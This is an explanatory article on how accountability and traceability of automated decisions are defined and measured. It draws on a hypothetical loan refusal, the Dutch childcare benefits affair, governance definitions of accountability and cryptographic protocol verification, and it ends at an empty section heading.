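# Accountability and traceability of machine decisions, and how they are defined and measured

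## Machine decisions and the question of who answers for them

Banks, insurers, hospitals and public agencies use software to make, or help make, decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan, which benefit claim to investigate or which patient to admit to a trial. Much of this software decides using a model, a mathematical rule whose settings come from past data instead of a programmer's instructions. A learned decision system is such a model together with the people and software around it. Someone turned down by one of these systems may want to know why, on what evidence, and who has to answer for the decision. Accountability usually means that somebody owes such an answer, though researchers also use the word in other senses. Traceability means that someone can use records to link a decision to its inputs, to the system's construction and to its purpose.

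### From past loans to a refusal

Suppose a lender buys a credit model that a software vendor built from records of 10,000 past loans. Each record contains facts about the borrower, such as income, debts and years in the job, and whether the loan was repaid. Training searches for the model settings, called parameters, that make its output match those outcomes as closely as possible across all the records. When training ends, the vendor sends the lender the parameters but keeps the records.

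The model takes a new applicant's facts and produces a score between 0 and 1. A higher score means the applicant more closely resembles people who repaid. The lender compares the score with a threshold it has chosen, 0.62. With *x* for the applicant's facts, θ for the model's parameters and *t* for the threshold, the lender approves the applicant if *f*(*x*, θ) ≥ *t* and otherwise refuses. On 1 March the vendor updates the model, replacing θ with new values. On 3 March the system scores an applicant at 0.58, and the lender refuses her.

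Information is lost at nearly every step. The 10,000 rows cover only people who once received a loan, so nobody knows how rejected applicants would have done. An outcome of "not repaid" looks the same whether the borrower lost her job or her bank misdirected a payment. Training turns the rows into parameters, and in general no one can tell from a parameter which loans raised or lowered it. The score then reduces all of the applicant's facts to one number, so a person with a high income and heavy debts and a person with a low income and no debts may both score 0.58. The threshold discards even more, since scores of 0.61 and 0.05 both lead to refusal. If the lender sends the usual short letter, the applicant learns little beyond the outcome.

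Several people also had a part in the decision. A manager at the lender commissioned the model and picked 0.62. The vendor's engineers chose the data and pushed the update. An operations team runs the system day to day, and a credit officer may review some of the refusals. The lender has the application, the vendor has the training data, and the February parameters survive only if someone at the vendor kept them.

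The applicant can reasonably ask five things:

1. Did the lender apply the rule it had announced?
2. Which version of the model decided?
3. What evidence supported the refusal?
4. What would have had to be different for her to get the loan?
5. Who must answer for the refusal?

Answering one of these questions does little to answer the others. If the lender proves that every applicant that week faced the same threshold of 0.62, the refused applicant still cannot tell whether the updated model or the old one produced her score of 0.58, or whether the old one would have approved her. If the vendor then shows that the March version was running, she still does not know whether paying off a credit card would have raised her score enough for approval. Even a fully documented refusal may be based on a debt that she cleared in January.

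The lender and the vendor can each say that the other must answer for the refusal. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described this problem in 1996 and named four barriers to accountability in a society that runs on computers. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, argues that learned systems raise all four. The loan case shows each of them. So many people contributed to the refusal that none of them clearly caused it. If the March update was faulty, the vendor can excuse the fault as an ordinary software bug. The clerk on the telephone can blame the computer. The vendor's licence terms may also disclaim liability for a product that the vendor still owns.

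That leaves the credit officer, if there is one, exposed to blame. *A Path towards Trustworthy and Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (Kroll, 2020) uses Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person whose only real function in an automated process is to take the blame when it fails. An officer who sees only the figure 0.58 can hardly account for the refusal they sign.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

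Thousands of Dutch families were in the applicant's position, with far more at stake. The Dutch state refunds part of parents' childcare costs, up to 96% for low-income households. It pays in advance and settles the final amount later. From 2013, the tax administration's benefits office used what it called a risk classification model to select applications for closer review. The fullest description of that model is in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, the 2020 investigation by the national data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens.

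The office trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications. This produced a scorecard that assigned points for several dozen indicators, including the distance between the family's home and the childcare centre. The points yielded a risk score between 0 and 1, which was higher the more an application resembled earlier incorrect ones. In principle, staff checked every application above 0.8 by hand, and then the highest scorers below that. According to one account given to the regulator, the top 100 simply went to caseworkers. Until October 2018, one indicator was whether the applicant held Dutch citizenship. A Dutch citizen with a second nationality counted as Dutch.

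A high score could delay a family's payments while the office asked for documents. The caseworker who requested them could not see which indicators had produced the score, and so could not tell a parent why the family had been picked out. Somebody in the organisation could have looked up the indicators, because the regulator later obtained eight scorecards dating from March 2016 to April 2019.

According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), parents who tried to find out which information was wrong, or which proof was missing, often got no answer. A missing signature on a childcare contract was enough for the office to reclaim everything it had paid, easily tens of thousands of euros. If the office had labelled parents as fraudsters and they owed more than €3,000, it added a finding of "deliberate intent or gross negligence" without checking, and they lost the right to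 repay in instalments. Institutions outside the Netherlands have also avoided scrutiny. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 disputes over AI systems, including this one, and lists avoiding scrutiny as one of six ways in which institutions respond to a challenge.

Some of the confusion was within the administration itself. *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems*, by Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe, describes a central database of risk signals that several divisions could write to, each by its own procedure, so a caseworker could not work out who had entered, changed or acted on a signal. One checkbox meant that a case needed further assessment, but staff at the debt collection centre took it to mean proven fraud and refused payment plans on that basis. The administration also kept a list of people it suspected, who stayed on it for 4.8 years on average. Until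 2019 it used data from that list to train and test risk models, so old suspicions were used as evidence for new ones.

The regulator had trouble getting answers as well. In July 2017 the tax administration wrote to it that nationality was not a criterion for selecting applicants for extra checks. In April 2019 the director of the benefits office conceded that this reply had been incorrect or incomplete. By then part of the evidence was missing. Nobody had documented the training runs from before March 2016. The administration stated that the citizenship indicator had been in use since 2013. This is probably true, because the admission went against the administration's own interest, but the regulator could not check it and limited its finding to the period from March 2016. An employee had also deleted the results of database searches on applicants' nationality, citing privacy rules, though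 one result turned up in a staff member's own files. The regulator could no longer establish whether the searches had run every month, as someone had ordered in 2013.

It concluded that the use of the citizenship indicator was unlawful and discriminatory, and it fined the finance minister €2.75 million for the office's handling of nationality data, as Computable reported. The cabinet had resigned over the affair in January 2021. Compensation is still unfinished. In June 2026, Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reported the newspaper NRC's finding that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims, which delayed help for the actual victims. Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reports that the government will probably miss its target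 of completing financial redress by the end of 2027, and that each year of delay costs about €200 million.

The model caused less of this than the affair's reputation suggests. Amnesty International calls it a small but important part of a scandal that also involved harsh rules, rigid readings of the law and ruthless debt recovery. According to btw.media's summary, a parliamentary inquiry in 2024 blamed all three branches of the state. With better records, a family whose benefits were reclaimed over one signature could have found out that the signature was the problem, and a court or regulator could have seen the policy at work years earlier, but the records would not have softened the policy itself.

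### Words for evidence and for answers

A few terms recur in all discussion of such cases, and people often use them loosely.

A log is the list of events a system records as it works, such as receiving an application, computing a score and sending a letter. A decision record gathers the information about one decision. For the refused applicant, that would be the facts she supplied, the model version, the score of 0.58, the threshold and the outcome. A lender can keep an enormous log and still be unable to assemble her record, for instance because no entry identifies the model version.

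Provenance is the recorded origin and history of a piece of data, a model or a decision. The provenance of her debt figure would include the credit bureau that supplied it and the date. The provenance of the model would include the 10,000 loans and the update of 1 March. A risk signal in the Dutch database had lost its provenance if no caseworker could connect it to an author.

Kroll defines an audit as an examination of evidence to make sure that it is materially correct, such as checking whether the lender's files on its March refusals are accurate. An assessment, in Kroll's terms, is a measurement, such as calculating how often the model turns away people who would have repaid. Both depend on retained evidence. Kroll's list includes specifications and tests from development; inputs, outputs and logs from operation; and performance monitoring after deployment. The Dutch office's training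 runs were undocumented, and later logging could not replace the missing development records. A system is auditable if it leaves enough trustworthy evidence for an outsider to check it, but in practice that evidence is hard for outsiders to obtain. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports spent two years pursuing the training data, model file and code of a model that the city of Rotterdam used to flag welfare recipients for investigation.

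Transparency is openness to inspection. The lender would be transparent if it published its threshold, or if the vendor published the parameters. Cooper and colleagues consider transparency necessary for accountability, since without it nobody can find the responsible party or the source of a harm, but they do not consider it sufficient. An applicant given a file of 50,000 parameters would still not know why she was refused, and publishing them does not oblige anyone to reply to her letter.

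An explanation describes how a decision came about, while a justification gives the reasons it was acceptable under some rule or standard. A lender that tells an applicant "Your debts brought the score down to 0.58, and we require 0.62" has explained its refusal. To justify the refusal, the lender would have to add that the law allows it to weigh debts this way and that it has good grounds for doing so. In the Dutch case, the benefits office could in principle have told a parent, accurately, that her lack of Dutch citizenship had raised her risk score. That would have explained her selection, but the regulator found no objective justification for it.

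### One word for several properties

The word "accountability" now covers many of these terms. Kroll separates three uses of it. The first is bookkeeping, in which an organisation keeps records that support a system's outcomes. The second is responsibility, which ties actions to consequences and which Kroll reserves for people, never machines. In the third and broadest use, a system is accountable if it respects the norms and values of the society around it. Other researchers mean a duty that an actor (here the lender) owes to a forum, meaning a person or body entitled to question and judge the actor. Still others mean a way of finding the party whose conduct broke a rule, or a mathematical proof that the lender decided every case by the rule it had fixed in advance.

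When a vendor advertises a credit model as accountable, a refused applicant cannot tell which of her questions it would settle, because the word covers several properties and a system can have any one of them without the others. Records might show that the March version of the model scored her, even though nobody at the vendor or the lender has a duty to hear her complaint. A proof that the lender applied its announced rule would hold even if the rule were a bad one. A manager who readily takes responsibility for the refusal may have no way to find out what caused it.

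## Accountability as a duty to answer to someone

Many researchers who study automated decisions take their definition of accountability from Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). Bovens, a scholar of European government, wanted a way to tell whether the European Union's institutions answer to anyone. He thought the word "accountability" had become too vague to help, because people used it for transparency, fairness, efficiency and good government in general. He narrowed it to a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is accountable to the forum if it has a duty to explain and justify what it did, the forum can question it and judge its conduct, and it may face consequences.

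### The parts of the definition

The actor can be a person or an organisation, so the credit officer, the lender and the vendor could each be one. The forum can be a superior, a journalist, a court, a parliament or an audit office. It does not have to be the actor's employer or client, as when a court judges a minister. The refused applicant could therefore be a forum for the lender, even though she has no authority over it.

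The duty to explain and justify can come from a statute, from custom or from the actor's own promise, as when a company volunteers for an audit, but the actor must always owe the account to a particular forum. Bovens does not count publicity or general information as giving an account. For example, a lender that publishes a brochure about its fair lending informs the public, but no particular person or body can question it.

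The forum must also be able to question the information it receives and ask whether the conduct was proper. If the lender sends the applicant one form letter and ignores her reply, it has informed her but has not accounted to her. After its questions, the forum judges the conduct and may approve it.

Scholars disagree about whether accountability also requires the threat of a penalty. Some think reporting and debate are enough. Bovens thinks that without a possible penalty, the actor is only sharing information voluntarily. But he avoids the word "sanction" because it suggests a legal punishment, and many ombudsmen cannot punish anyone yet still win redress for people. His wider term, "consequences", covers fines, vetoes and resignations as well as the embarrassment of explaining oneself on television. Someone other than the forum can impose them. For example, an ombudsman may expose waste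 that only parliament can stop.

Accountability in this sense concerns conduct that has already happened. If the lender consults borrowers' groups before it buys a model, the groups are participating in its policy. If a regulator orders the lender to lower the threshold from 0.62, the regulator is controlling it. Neither is accountability, because the lender has not explained a refusal to anyone.

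### Penalties for silence and penalties for bad decisions

Staffan Lindberg (2013), in *Mapping accountability*, thinks this definition merely rewords an older idea. He counted well over 100 subtypes and uses of the word in the literature and reduced them to five conditions. An agent gives an account, the account covers a particular domain, and a principal receives it. The principal has a right to make the agent report on its decisions in that domain and explain or justify them, and a right to sanction the agent for failing to do so.

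P must therefore be able to punish a failure to give information or reasons, but need not be able to punish a bad decision. Lindberg also gives the example of ombudsmen, who usually cannot penalise an office for what it decided but can go to court if it withholds information or reasons. Similarly, an elected politician may be able to demand a full explanation from a civil servant but have no power to demote one who followed the rules.

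Suppose an ombudsman asks the lender why it refused an applicant who scored 0.58. The lender answers fully and honestly, but the ombudsman considers the threshold far too high. Under Lindberg's definition, the lender is accountable even if nothing more can happen to it. Under Bovens's definition, the ombudsman's verdict on the refusal itself may have consequences for the lender, such as bad publicity. In the Dutch benefits affair, the tax administration failed to give a proper account when it sent the regulator an incorrect letter in 2017, while the later fine was a penalty for its conduct.

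Kacianka and Pretschner (2021) express such definitions as causal models in *Designing Accountable Systems* and point out that this difference greatly affects how engineers should design a system. A lender that can be penalized only for failing to answer has to keep enough information to answer questions. If it can also be penalized for refusing the loan, it will want evidence that the refusal was sound, such as test results for the March update.

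Lindberg adds that there must be a standard for an adequate account and evidence of what the actor did. If no rule or custom determines what a lender must tell refused applicants, an applicant cannot show that the lender told her too little.

### A virtue or a mechanism

People also call an official or a firm "accountable" as praise, meaning that they behave openly, fairly and responsively. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens (2010) calls this accountability as a virtue and calls the relationship between actor and forum accountability as a mechanism. Researchers who study the mechanism ask whether someone can call the actor to account afterwards, however well or badly the actor behaves.

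Accountability as a virtue is hard to measure because people disagree about what good conduct is. Around 1940, two scholars of public administration, Herman Finer and Carl Friedrich, argued over what makes a civil servant responsible. Finer thought civil servants should obey the government of the day, while Friedrich thought they should respond to what the public needs. A civil servant who softened a harsh order might be responsible by Friedrich's standard but would not be by Finer's. People also often use the word for rhetorical effect. Bovens reports a count by Melvin Dubnick, who found that 50 to 70 bills in each two-year term of the US Congress between 2001 and 2006 had "accountability" in their titles, though most of them hardly used the word again.

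A lender can have the virtue of accountability without the mechanism. It might write long, candid letters to every applicant it refuses, even though nobody could do anything if it stopped. A secretive and hostile lender might still have to answer to a court. The applicant is safer with the mechanism because it does not depend on the lender's goodwill.

### From officials to software

Maranke Wieringa applied Bovens's definition to software in *What to account for when accounting for algorithms* (2020). She collected 242 articles published between 2008 and 2018, selected 93 as the core, and sorted their arguments by the parts of the definition. She treats algorithmic accountability as an ordinary accountability relationship in which the thing to explain or justify is an algorithmic system.

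The review found many possible actors among the people who decide what a system should do, those who develop it and those who use it. In the loan case, these are the manager who picked 0.62, the vendor's engineers and the credit officer. How much the officer can explain depends on how the lender has arranged the work. An officer who must approve every refusal can say why they agreed, while one who can only interrupt an automatic process can say why they let it run. If the system refuses people with no human involved, no officer has a reason to give.

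There are also many possible forums, and they judge by different standards. A court asks whether the lender obeyed the law, an auditor asks whether its controls work, and a professional body asks whether the engineers tested the model competently. The lender may satisfy one forum and fail another, a difficulty Bovens calls the problem of many eyes.

Wieringa argues that the account should cover a system's whole life, from the decision to build it through testing to maintenance. This requires records, because someone who inspects a finished model cannot tell who considered it good enough or why anyone wanted it. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) builds on a proposal called reviewability, under which an organisation records relevant information at every stage, beginning when it commissions the system. The lender's file would then include the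 manager's reasons for buying a credit model.

The amount of information, the depth of questioning and the severity of the consequences can vary independently, so Wieringa recommends assessing them separately. For example, a lender might send a regulator 400 pages a year and never receive a question about them.

### The public as a third party

Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *A relationship and not a thing*, doubt that an actor and a forum are enough for accountability. Developers know most about their systems and choose what to document, and they have an incentive not to investigate harms they could be liable for. When a regulator leaves companies to assess themselves, its standard for a good assessment tends to shift towards what suits the companies. For instance, if the lender reports only the complaints it has upheld, the regulator may come to treat a low number as proof of fair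 lending.

Their remedy is to give the public a formal role, with access to the documentation and the power to contest both the developer's claims and the regulator's verdict, mainly in court. They model this on environmental impact assessments, because the public can go to court to challenge a regulator's judgment of one.

Bovens's definition can accommodate this. He describes chains in which a minister is a forum for civil servants and an actor before parliament, and a regulator could similarly be a forum for the lender and an actor before the public. Metcalf and colleagues predict that the first relationship will decay without the second. The main weakness of their remedy, which they document themselves, is that American courts generally require a particular person with a particular injury. Robert Williams could sue because Detroit police wrongly arrested him after using facial recognition.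 Other people put at risk by biased training data cannot sue until something happens to them. A credit model that slightly disadvantages thousands of borrowers may leave none of them with a case.

### Four words and one mistake

Responsibility, liability and transparency often accompany accountability, but each can occur alone. A lender might refuse an applicant because its system counted a debt she had already repaid.

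A data engineer at the vendor had skipped the check that would have caught the error. She is responsible because she caused the harm through her own fault, but she has left the company, nobody can question her, she owes no compensation and her work is secret. The lender's insurer is liable because it has to cover the applicant's losses, though it did nothing wrong and owes nobody an explanation. The university group that wrote the program for merging credit files is transparent because it has published every line of the code. But the program worked as intended, its licence excludes liability and the group answers to no one for the refusal. The lender's complaints director is accountable because she must justify the refusal to an ombudsman and may lose her bonus. This is true even though the hearing is confidential, she took the job last week and she will pay the applicant nothing.

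Cooper and colleagues describe the accountable party as the one who steps forward to answer and the liable party as the one who steps forward to compensate. They think people who cause harm through a fault should almost always be among the actors, and people who suffer it should almost always be part of the forum. They would therefore be dissatisfied with the arrangement in this example, and would want the applicant included in the forum and the vendor required to appear before it.

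### Nissenbaum's barriers and machine learning

Nissenbaum's four barriers explain why the people who should answer so often don't. She used the philosopher Joel Feinberg's account of blame, in which a person is to blame for a harm if they caused it and acted faultily. Cooper and colleagues examine how machine learning affects each barrier.

Many hands make the cause of a harm hard to find. Nissenbaum described companies where no single person makes all the decisions, separate teams write separate modules, programs depend on other programs, and hardware can also fail. Machine learning adds the people who select the data, define what the model should predict, train dozens of versions, choose one and monitor it. Developers also often start from a general-purpose model that many people at another company built. Cooper and colleagues still regard tracing a harm through all these contributions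 as a technical problem that people can solve.

"Bugs" make it hard to tell who is at fault. If programmers regard errors as a natural hazard, nobody seems to have done anything wrong. This excuse can weaken as testing tools improve, because errors that were once unavoidable become careless. Machine learning has strengthened it again, since every statistical model makes mistakes and engineers are suspicious of one that appears to make none. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin cancer detector with an accuracy of 94%. Its developers can tell a patient with a wrong result that they always expected some errors. If accuracy later falls well below 94%, they can call that a bug too, even if they neglected to check how the detector would perform on new kinds of patients.

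People also use the computer as a scapegoat, which Nissenbaum compared to blaming the bullet for a shooting. With machine learning, they can put this excuse in mathematical terms. The detector's developers may say that it performs exactly as guaranteed, as if nobody had chosen to release it with that error rate. They may blame chance, because changing the order of the training examples can produce detectors of surprisingly different quality. When critics said Northpointe's software for assessing defendants was biased, the company replied that different measures of fairness are incompatible and pointed to one on which the software showed no bias.

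The last barrier, ownership without liability, protects owners from the consequences of a harm even when its cause and who was at fault are clear. Some software companies disclaim liability in their licences and now also cite trade secrets to keep out independent auditors. Makers of automated products blame the user, as happened after accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot. Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability for a range of harms, which would make the party best able to prevent a harm pay for it without proof of fault. This would compensate victims and give companies a reason to take care, but a company could still pay without explaining what happened.

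The barriers can weaken. Many machine learning researchers developed methods to reduce bias and came to expect other developers to deal with it, when they could have dismissed discriminatory results as an inevitable product of biased data. This shows that a profession can change what it excuses, but such a change does not by itself give a person who suffers discrimination anyone to question.

### A model from a chain of suppliers

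Organisations often use outside suppliers to design their systems. *Accountability Capture* (2025) reports a survey in which 65% of responses named in-house staff among the designers of the organisation's system, 41% named contractors or consultants, 32% firms hired to build a custom system, 30% general-purpose commercial systems and 17% open-source work. These figures add up to far more than 100%, so many systems had more than one kind of contributor.

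Bovens describes four ways a forum can deal with many hands inside one organisation. It can call to account the organisation as a whole, its head, any member on behalf of all, or each person according to what they did. He finds the last morally the most adequate, but it requires the forum to know who did what. The applicant would do best to pursue the organisation as a whole, because she would not need to find out who picked the threshold. But this would call only the lender to account. The vendor is a separate organisation, and it may have built on a third company's model. Martin, whose work Wieringa reviews, argues that a vendor willingly becomes part of the decisions its product supports and so must respect the norms that govern them. Even if the vendor has that duty, the duty does not give the applicant a way to question the vendor.

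Lindberg's idea of a domain helps divide the duty to answer between the lender and the vendor. The lender answers for buying the model and for choosing 0.62, and the vendor answers for the training data and the March update. The applicant questions the lender, and the lender, as a customer, questions the vendor. This works if each contract gives the buyer a right to ask and permission to pass on the answer. Where the vendor's licence forbids that, the lender still has to justify relying on a system it cannot explain.

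### A forum that cannot follow the account

A lender could send a judge all 50,000 of its model's parameters and invite any questions. This would literally satisfy Bovens's definition, but a judge who cannot interpret the numbers cannot tell whether they are adequate. Kemper and Kolkman conclude in *Transparent to whom* that nobody can hold an algorithm to account without a critical audience, meaning people who understand the material well enough to challenge it. Wieringa notes that lawyers and judges often lack technical knowledge, while technical experts may not know the law.

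The judge is better off under Lindberg's definition, because the judge can sanction the lender if the explanation is unsatisfactory. If the judge says that the parameters explain nothing, the lender must try again. But a clear, false explanation might fully satisfy the judge, so a forum needs expert help to detect one.

Whoever is owed the account may also need to act early. Wieringa's *Hey SyRI, tell me about algorithmic accountability* examines a Dutch system that linked government data to flag possible welfare fraud. Accountability depended mostly on politicians noticing problems before the system went into use. The problems they missed were very difficult for others to correct later.

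### A forum with no power to punish

Suppose the lender sets up a customer panel that can question managers about refusals but cannot fine them or reverse a decision. The panel can still be a forum under Bovens's definition if managers have a duty to answer and its criticism reaches a regulator or newspaper that may act on it. Lindberg's definition requires the panel to have some right to sanction managers who will not answer, though the sanction may be informal. If managers can stop attending whenever they like, they are held to account only as much as they choose. The panel would meet neither definition if nobody heard its criticism.

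A public register has no panel, so it becomes part of an accountability relationship only when someone, perhaps a journalist or a member of parliament, uses it to question a department that has to reply. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026) studied the Canadian government's register of its AI systems and found that it nominally makes human decision-makers responsible but obscures how automation shapes their decisions.

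### The system as the actor

Some people would treat the system itself as the actor, and Wieringa observes that the logic of delegation seems to support this. Ministers delegate work to civil servants, who answer to the ministers for it. Civil servants now delegate some of that work to software, so perhaps the software should answer for its share.

A language model connected to the lender's records could answer the applicant's questions, but it is less clear whether it could be accountable. Lindberg requires an accountable agent to have some discretion, and he excludes puppets that only carry out another's will. The credit model is a puppet in this sense because it produces a score for a rule that a manager set. An AI agent that decides which records to fetch and which applicants to call has more discretion.

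Consequences are a greater obstacle. The lender could retrain or delete the system, but the lender and the vendor would bear the cost. Cooper and colleagues argue that software cannot bear blame because it lacks intentions, and that talk of "accountable algorithms" distracts from the people who build and own them. Even if future systems had intentions, replacing the lender with the system as the actor would deprive the applicant of the only party able to give her the loan. If the system became an additional actor, the lender would still have to answer for it, as a director answers for staff. Lindberg (2009), in *Accountability*, remarks that puppets sometimes become scapegoats in practice.

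### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines will cause some harms for which nobody is responsible. His argument has roughly four premises:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can foresee and control it well enough.
2. A learning machine can change the rules by which it acts, so neither its maker nor its operator can always foresee and control what it does.
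3. The machine cannot be responsible itself.
4. People will use such machines anyway, including where a harm calls for someone to be responsible.

If all four are true, some harms will have no one who can fairly take responsibility for them.

Critics can object that the first premise demands too much. A dog's owner may be responsible for a bite without having foreseen that particular bite, because the owner knew that dogs bite. The lender likewise knows its model will turn away some people who would have repaid, and chose to accept that. Cooper and colleagues similarly call a model's margin of error the result of human decisions. A defender of Matthias can answer that this makes the lender responsible for taking a risk, not for the particular mistake. This defence is more convincing when nobody had reason to expect that kind of harm.

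Matthias's second premise is most plausible for systems that keep learning while in use. The vendor's credit model does not change between updates, so the vendor can run it on thousands of test applicants before releasing it. People also choose what a model should aim for, as the legal scholars Coglianese and Lehr, cited by Wieringa, stress. But Wieringa also reports that developers of very complex learning systems may be unable to adequately predict or control how those systems behave.

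Someone who accepts the third premise can still hold an organisation responsible when no individual is. Bovens notes that most Western countries already recognise corporate liability in civil, administrative and even criminal law. This reply is incomplete, because a defender of Matthias will ask how an organisation can have foresight and control that none of its members has.

The fourth premise describes a choice. Matthias thought giving up learning machines was unrealistic, and he was probably right about society as a whole. But a single lender can go back to a simple points table if it cannot answer for anything more complicated.

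The argument, if it succeeds, shows only that there may be no one to blame. A law can still require the lender to answer for every refusal, whoever or whatever caused it, just as the new complaints director had to answer for an error made before she arrived. Even if no one could have predicted a score of 0.58, the forum can then ask why the lender bought the model, how it tested the March update and what it did when the applicant complained.

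### What the refused applicant gets

The applicant can use Bovens's definition to check whether anyone owes her an answer. The lender is the obvious actor. She has to find out whether it has a duty to justify the refusal to her or to a body acting for her, whether she or that body can ask follow-up questions, and what consequences the lender may face if its answers are poor or never come. If any of this is missing, she knows what to demand from the lender or from lawmakers. The duty itself has to come from law, a contract, custom or the lender's own commitment, not from the definition.

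If the duty exists, it settles her question about who must answer for the refusal and entitles her to put her other four questions to the lender. She may still get wrong answers. For example, the lender could tell her that the February model produced her score when the March model did, and she would have no way to find out.

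## Accountability as finding who caused a violation

False answers like the lender's are a familiar problem in computer security, where researchers study online elections, auctions and contract signing in which participants may cheat and then blame each other. They call a system accountable if a judge can identify the culprits from the evidence whenever something violates a stated goal. Unlike the forum in Bovens's definition, this judge doesn't ask anyone to justify their actions.

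### A goal, a judge and a verdict

Much of this work builds on the definition in *Accountability: Definition and Relationship to Verifiability* (Küsters, Truderung and Vogt, 2010). A protocol specifies what each participant should do. A goal describes the acceptable outcomes, such as an announced election result that matches the votes. A judge examines the evidence and issues a verdict against participants who broke the protocol. Küsters and Müller (2017) point out in *Cryptographic Security Analysis of E-voting Systems* that judging usually means running a fixed set of checks on public information, so a voter or a journalist could do it.

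The judge must meet two conditions. Fairness means never blaming a participant who followed the protocol. Completeness means reaching a verdict whenever a violation of the covered kind occurs. To say what is covered, the designers write rules of the form

α ⇒ ψ₁ | ψ₂ | … | ψₖ

Here α is a set of possible violations and each ψ is a verdict, such as "the vendor cheated" or "the vendor or the lender cheated". If a violation in α occurs, the judge must issue one of the listed verdicts or a more precise one. Designers who want the judge to name an individual leave the "or" verdicts off the list.

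A judge can easily meet either condition without the other. It can be fair by never blaming anyone, or catch every culprit by blaming everyone.

A weaker property, verifiability, requires only that the judge notice the violation. Suppose three honest voters choose candidate A, two dishonest voters take part, and the announced result is two votes each, so at least one honest vote is missing. Verifiability lets the judge reject the result, while accountability also lets the judge identify who lost or changed the vote. Küsters and Müller think election designers should aim for accountability, because verifiability alone is usually not enough in practice. In their approach, the goal may be defined to allow up to *k* lost votes. The judge may also miss a violation with some small probability δ, since many voters never check their ballots.

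Küsters, Truderung and Vogt applied their definitions to contract-signing, voting and auction protocols and found unexpected weaknesses. One protocol was unusable in practice, and they proposed a repair.

### When the evidence fits two culprits

Künnemann, Esiyok and Backes (2018), in *Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols*, describe a small protocol called Whodunit for which no correct verdict exists. To apply it to the lender and the vendor, suppose the vendor tells the lender which model version is running, and both report that version to an auditor. The vendor reports "March" and the lender reports "February". The lender may have changed the message, or the vendor may have told the lender one thing and the auditor another. The auditor sees the same two reports either way, so always blaming the same party, whether lender or vendor, will sometimes condemn an innocent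 one.

A digital signature solves this. The vendor must sign its message to the lender, and the lender must pass the signed message on to the auditor. The lender cannot forge the vendor's signature, so if the auditor receives a signed "February" from the lender and "March" from the vendor, the vendor gave two different answers. Künnemann and colleagues used Tamarin, an automatic checker for security protocols. It found a counterexample to each way of assigning blame in the original protocol and proved the repaired version correct.

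### The smallest groups that suffice

Identifying everyone who broke the protocol is often impossible, because participants can break it unseen. Someone who broke it also may not have caused the violation. *Programs as Actual Causes* (Datta, Garg and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with the film *Flight*, in which a pilot drinks and takes cocaine before a plane goes into a dive. The pilot broke the rules, but the plane dived because maintenance staff had failed to replace a part. He might deserve to lose his licence, but not to be convicted for the deaths.

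Künnemann and colleagues therefore look for the participants whose misconduct caused the violation. A group *S* is a cause if it meets three conditions:

1. The violation happened, and everyone in *S* deviated from the protocol.
2. The violation would still have happened if everyone outside *S* had behaved properly.
3. No smaller group within *S* meets the first two conditions.

The correct verdict is the set of all such groups. In symbols, for an actual course of events *t* that violates the goal,

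verdict(*t*) = { *S* : *S* is minimal such that, in some comparable course of events *t*′, only *S* deviates and the goal still fails }.

The verdict is the set of parties who caused the violation, and it is empty if nothing went wrong. A protocol provides accountability if the judge can always work out this set from the evidence alone.

Suppose the lender pays out large loans only if two credit officers, Ana and Ben, both sign. They approve a loan to a friend who has no income. If either had behaved properly and refused to sign, the other could not have approved the loan alone. Only the two together were sufficient to cause the violation, so the verdict is {{Ana, Ben}}, meaning that they caused it jointly.

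Now suppose Ana and Ben can each open the applicant's file, and each sells a copy to the same broker. If Ben had behaved properly, the broker would still have bought the file from Ana, so Ana's sale alone is enough to cause the leak. The same is true of Ben's, so the pair is no longer minimal. The verdict is {{Ana}, {Ben}}, which means that each independently caused the leak, not that one of them did it and the judge cannot tell which. If a third officer, Carla, gave away her password but nobody used it, she broke a rule but appears in neither verdict.

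Groups that could have caused a violation can also overlap. Datta and colleagues describe a computer user who checks a website's key with three notaries and trusts the majority. All three falsely vouch for an attacker's key. Any two false answers would have been enough, so there are three possible guilty groups, each made up of two notaries and the attacker. In each case, the third notary's reply mattered only because the user was waiting for it.

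The verdict also depends on which alternative courses of events count as comparable. Künnemann and colleagues imagine a hospital where a doctor can open another doctor's patient files alone in an emergency, or can ask the chief of medicine to sign as well. In their example, a doctor and the chief together misuse the two-signature route. Because the doctor could have used the emergency route, the doctor alone is enough to cause the violation, and the verdict excludes the chief. The natural objection is that the doctor did not use that route. Künnemann and colleagues therefore compare only courses of events in which the hospital's trusted monitoring software took the same path as it did in the actual events. The verdict then includes both the doctor and the chief, but they acknowledge that researchers on causation have not agreed on how to choose the alternatives.

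An automatic checker can look for mistakes before anyone relies on a protocol. Künnemann and colleagues' first version of the hospital example contained errors, and the checker found two attacks in five seconds. It also took less than a minute to verify a simplified model of Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that helps website owners detect certificates issued without their permission. These checks required a fixed list of participants. In *Verifying Accountability for Unbounded Sets of Participants*, Morio and Künnemann (2020) replaced the names with blanks, as in "any officer who signed an ineligible loan", so the lender could hire staff without redoing the proof.

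Few people run such checks. Tudorache, Kurtev and van den Brand (2026), in *Bridging Theory and Practice*, reviewed 53 recent studies that used Tamarin or a similar tool, ProVerif. They counted 38 occurrences of authentication (whether participants are who they claim to be) and only 7 of accountability. They suggest accountability takes more work because the analyst has to model the evidence and the judge as well as the messages.

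### Private messages

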